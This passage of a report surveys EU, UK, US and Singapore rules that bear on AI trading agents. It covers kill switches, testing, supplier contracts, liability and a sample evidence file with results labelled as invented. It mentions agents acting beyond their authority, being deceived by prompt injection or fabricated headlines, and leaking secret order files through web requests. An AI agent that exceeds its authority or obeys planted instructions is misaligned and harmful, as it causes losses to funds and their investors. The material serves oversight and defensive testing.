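The EU's main technical standard for algorithmic trading is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which supplements the MiFID II directive. It applies to investment firms whose software decides details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. It generally does not cover fund managers unless they trade as direct members of an exchange, but it does cover their brokers. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

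RTS 6 is much more specific than the American rule. A firm must:

- test a new or substantially changed algorithm in an environment separate from live trading;
- limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends;
- disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a named member of staff restarts it;
- be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately;
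- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds;
- assess its own systems every year and have senior management approve the report.

The limit on repeated executions would stop a runaway agent even if every order were a normal size. The testing duty is harder to apply, because a model supplier can change the agent's behaviour without the firm changing any code. On a cautious reading, a new model version counts as a substantial change, so the firm should retest before using it. Human approval might take an agent outside RTS 6, but a firm would be unwise to rely on that if its traders approve everything by habit.

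The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, investment firms and most authorised EU fund managers, though it exempts the smallest managers of alternative funds. It deals with technology failures and attacks, so it applies to a research agent that never trades as well as to a trading agent. Firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, test the systems behind important functions at least yearly, and plan how to leave a supplier. Contracts must cover where the supplier processes data and how it protects that data, and for important functions they must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit.

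A firm has to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An agent that leaks a file of planned orders could cause such an incident, depending on the leak's effects. Four hours is little time to find out what the agent read and sent, so the logs have to be searchable before an incident happens. The supplier register should include any router between the firm and its model.

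### American bank guidance that leaves agents out

For 15 years American banks managed the risk of faulty models under a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

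A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered. A bank's trading system may therefore be only partly covered. In a design like the one Rizvani and colleagues tested, the neural network that forecasts prices would be covered, but a generative model that scores headlines would not.

Under the footnote, banks are still expected to apply their own risk management and governance to agents, as to any other system outside the guidance, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including agents. Until the agencies issue something more specific, bankers have to work out most of the details themselves, which American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*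 criticizes.

A fund can still borrow two ideas from the guidance. "Effective challenge" means having a model criticised by people who are qualified, independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to force changes. Aggregate risk is the danger that several models share a weakness, as when two agents read the same news feed.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Records that would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
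| Market access rule | Brokers with direct market access | Reasons for each limit, tests of hard blocks, the yearly review and certificate |
| RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm, and direct exchange members | Pre-launch tests, kill-switch drills, alert times, the yearly self-assessment |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms | Supplier register and contracts, yearly security tests, incident logs |
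| Bank model-risk guidance | Mainly large American banks, as guidance without legal force | List of models, independent reviews, monitoring results; for agents, the bank's own policy |

### What supervisors expect of agents

FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, that their many steps can be hard to trace, and that they may disclose sensitive data. It describes practices such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and when, and having people check the results. FINRA says the report creates no new legal requirements. A 2027 edition had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

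FINRA does not seem to be planning a different standard for AI either. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October that using AI does not change firms' supervisory duties, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He wants named people to be accountable for the models and to review their results, and he expects this to matter more as agents become more autonomous.

Britain's FCA takes much the same view but has published more about agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator's recent guidance leaves responsibility with the firm and its senior managers even when another company supplies the system. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* reports the same central expectation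 for fund managers. A kill-switch drill during a simulated crash would be good evidence that a control works under stress, which a written policy cannot show.

The FCA is also building its own agent to oversee transaction reporting by about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026). With such tools, a supervisor could ask about strange orders before the firm has noticed them.

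The Bank of England supervises banks' models under principles that took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks with permission to calculate their own capital requirements and, unlike their American counterpart, do not exclude generative AI. A large bank trading in both London and New York may therefore find it simplest to document its agents to the British standard everywhere.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told firms in May 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI tools, including tools that staff use without formal approval. That statement concerned services to retail investors, so it is only indirect guidance for a hedge fund. The EU's AI Act does not list trading among its high-risk uses.

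Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, MAS, has gone furthest towards rules specific to AI. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Under the guidelines, firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate how much harm each use could do, and apply controls proportionate to that harm, from testing before launch to monitoring afterwards. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. A firm that has already listed its agents' inputs, permissions and attack paths would have done much of this work.

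### The lawmakers' letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about retail brokers that let customers connect AI agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The members asked whether the agency requires or recommends order limits, approval procedures and transaction logs. They also asked whether it has assessed the risk that agents act on manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumours, and whether similar agents might trade as a herd.

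The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have replied privately. The signatories belong to the minority party and sent a request, not a subpoena, so the lack of a public answer is weak evidence of what the agency thinks.

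### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a month before the letter, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use and that the SEC will not dictate which models they choose. He argues that rules tied to today's technology would become outdated. The research on attacks gives him some support. If a regulator had required filters for planted instructions a few years ago, firms would have had to spend money on a defence that misses fabricated headlines.

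Critics reply that a general principle can leave it unclear who is responsible. elmerdata.ai describes a case in which a broker provides the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects the two. Each can then say that someone else deployed the agent. Warner (2026), a Democratic senator, told the US Treasury that the lack of clarity about agents puts financial institutions and their customers at risk. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that a British parliamentary committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury in January for a "wait-and-see" approach.

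According to FSOC (2026), industry participants at a March 2026 roundtable of American financial regulators wanted flexible principles, but some also asked regulators to update their expectations for testing generative AI and for human oversight of agents.

The neutral rules seem good enough at assigning responsibility when a fund builds and runs its own agent, because there is nobody else to blame. They are much weaker at defining adequate care. None of the American rules described here specifies how many attacks a fund should try, what failure rate is acceptable, or whether a new model version requires a retest. A short list of minimum tests would help without naming any technology, and RTS 6 shows that regulators can write one.

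### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Retail platforms' terms put most of the loss on the customer. Under Robinhood's disclosures, customers assume all risk for an agent's trades, and for their data once it reaches the AI provider, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. The company classes connected agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. Other platforms add safeguards. Public requires customers to approve an agent before it goes live, and Coinbase lets them cap its trades and spending. The SEC has not publicly said whether a disclaimer also removes a broker's legal duties.

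A broker's electronic trading agreement usually makes the client responsible for every order sent with its credentials, whoever or whatever sent it. Institutions negotiate their contracts, and a large client may win exceptions for the broker's own errors. But it is unlikely to persuade the broker to cover losses because its AI agent acted on a false headline.

Model suppliers usually cap their liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. If the example fund pays its supplier $300,000 a year and a runaway agent costs it $2.4 million, this cap would leave at least $2.1 million uncovered, even if the supplier were clearly at fault. Fault would also be hard to prove, because a model that sells on a convincing false report may be working as described.

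The remaining loss falls on the fund's investors unless they can recover it from the manager. Many fund agreements make the manager liable only for gross negligence, fraud or deliberate misconduct, though a contract cannot entirely remove an American adviser's duties to its clients. Records of tests and limits matter most in such a dispute. A manager who tested the agent and fixed a weakness can defend a loss far more easily than one who never tested it. A manager who found the weakness and did not fix it may be in the worst position.

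Before connecting an agent to a broker, the fund should settle in writing who pays for a mistaken order, how quickly the broker will cancel orders on request, and whether insurance covers losses from AI. It should also check whether the policy excludes losses caused by a deceived agent, because a policy written to cover hacking may not cover a trade that the fund's own system placed with valid credentials.

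### How many firms have these controls

No public survey seems to measure how many trading firms have a kill switch for their agents. The survey that Wang and Saxena cite, in which 72% of American banks fell short, combines kill switches with procedures for reporting failures and covers AI models in general. A bank could therefore be in the 72% and still have an excellent kill switch on its trading desk. Anyone using such a figure should check who paid for the survey, since companies that sell AI controls benefit from results showing that firms lack them.

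In a survey of 118 British financial firms published by the Bank of England and the FCA in November 2024, 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Only 2% of uses made decisions with full autonomy. Firms have a reason to look well run when answering their own supervisor, so the 46% is probably a low estimate. The share of autonomous uses has very likely grown in the two years since.

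*5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI or on suppliers' cybersecurity. The article is for financial planners and wealth managers, whose controls may be simpler than a hedge fund's.

### A one-page evidence file

An examiner, a client or a new risk manager should be able to see on one page what the fund claims about its agents and the evidence for each claim. Each claim should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "The agent cannot send more than $10 million of orders in a day" can be checked in an afternoon, but "the agent is secure" is too vague to test.

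The page should give the model version and the date of the settings, and point to the full test records. If the model or settings change, the results no longer count until someone repeats the tests. Katten warns that documents a firm gives examiners can later become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises keeping business records separate from legal analysis. The fund should still include bad results, because an examiner who finds an omitted one in the logs will doubt everything else on the page.

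The example fund's file for December 2026 might look like this, with invented results:

| Claim | Control | Latest test result | Owner | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent cannot send more than $10 million of orders a day | Limit in the order gate | Gate rejected all 40 orders above the limit | Risk manager | 11 January 2027 |
| Trading stops even if the agent's software freezes | Kill switch at the gate and broker | Broker cancelled every unfilled order within 4 seconds | Head of trading | 11 January 2027 |
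| Unverified news changes a holding by at most $1 million | Cap outside the model | No breach in 300 independent trials; true rate probably below 1% | Risk manager | 1 February 2027 |
| Source checks rarely stop genuine news | Fast second-source check | Checks blocked or badly delayed 6 of 200 real announcements (3%) | Head of research | 1 February 2027 |
| The agent trades on correct holdings | Comparison with the broker before each order | Caught all 25 false records | Head of operations | 1 February 2027 |
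| Secret notes cannot leave in a web request | No outside requests after a secret file is open | No leak in 300 independent attempts by attackers who could adapt | Head of security | 1 March 2027 |
| Searches do not reveal planned trades | Local copies of filings | Failed: observer guessed the direction in 26 of 40 projects | Head of research | 11 January 2027 |
| The fund can replay any order | Full logs and dated memory | Replayed 19 of 20; one lacked a tool result | Compliance officer | 11 January 2027 |
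| The model supplier deletes prompts after 30 days | Contract | Fund cannot test this; relies on the supplier's audit report | Compliance officer | Contract review, 1 March 2027 |

The failed search test is the result that needs a decision. An observer guessing at random would get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time, so the queries probably reveal something. Until the retest, the fund could keep its agent off the open web when it researches planned trades in small companies, where a leak would cost most. The head of research is responsible for both the fix and the research it would slow down, so someone else should run the January test.
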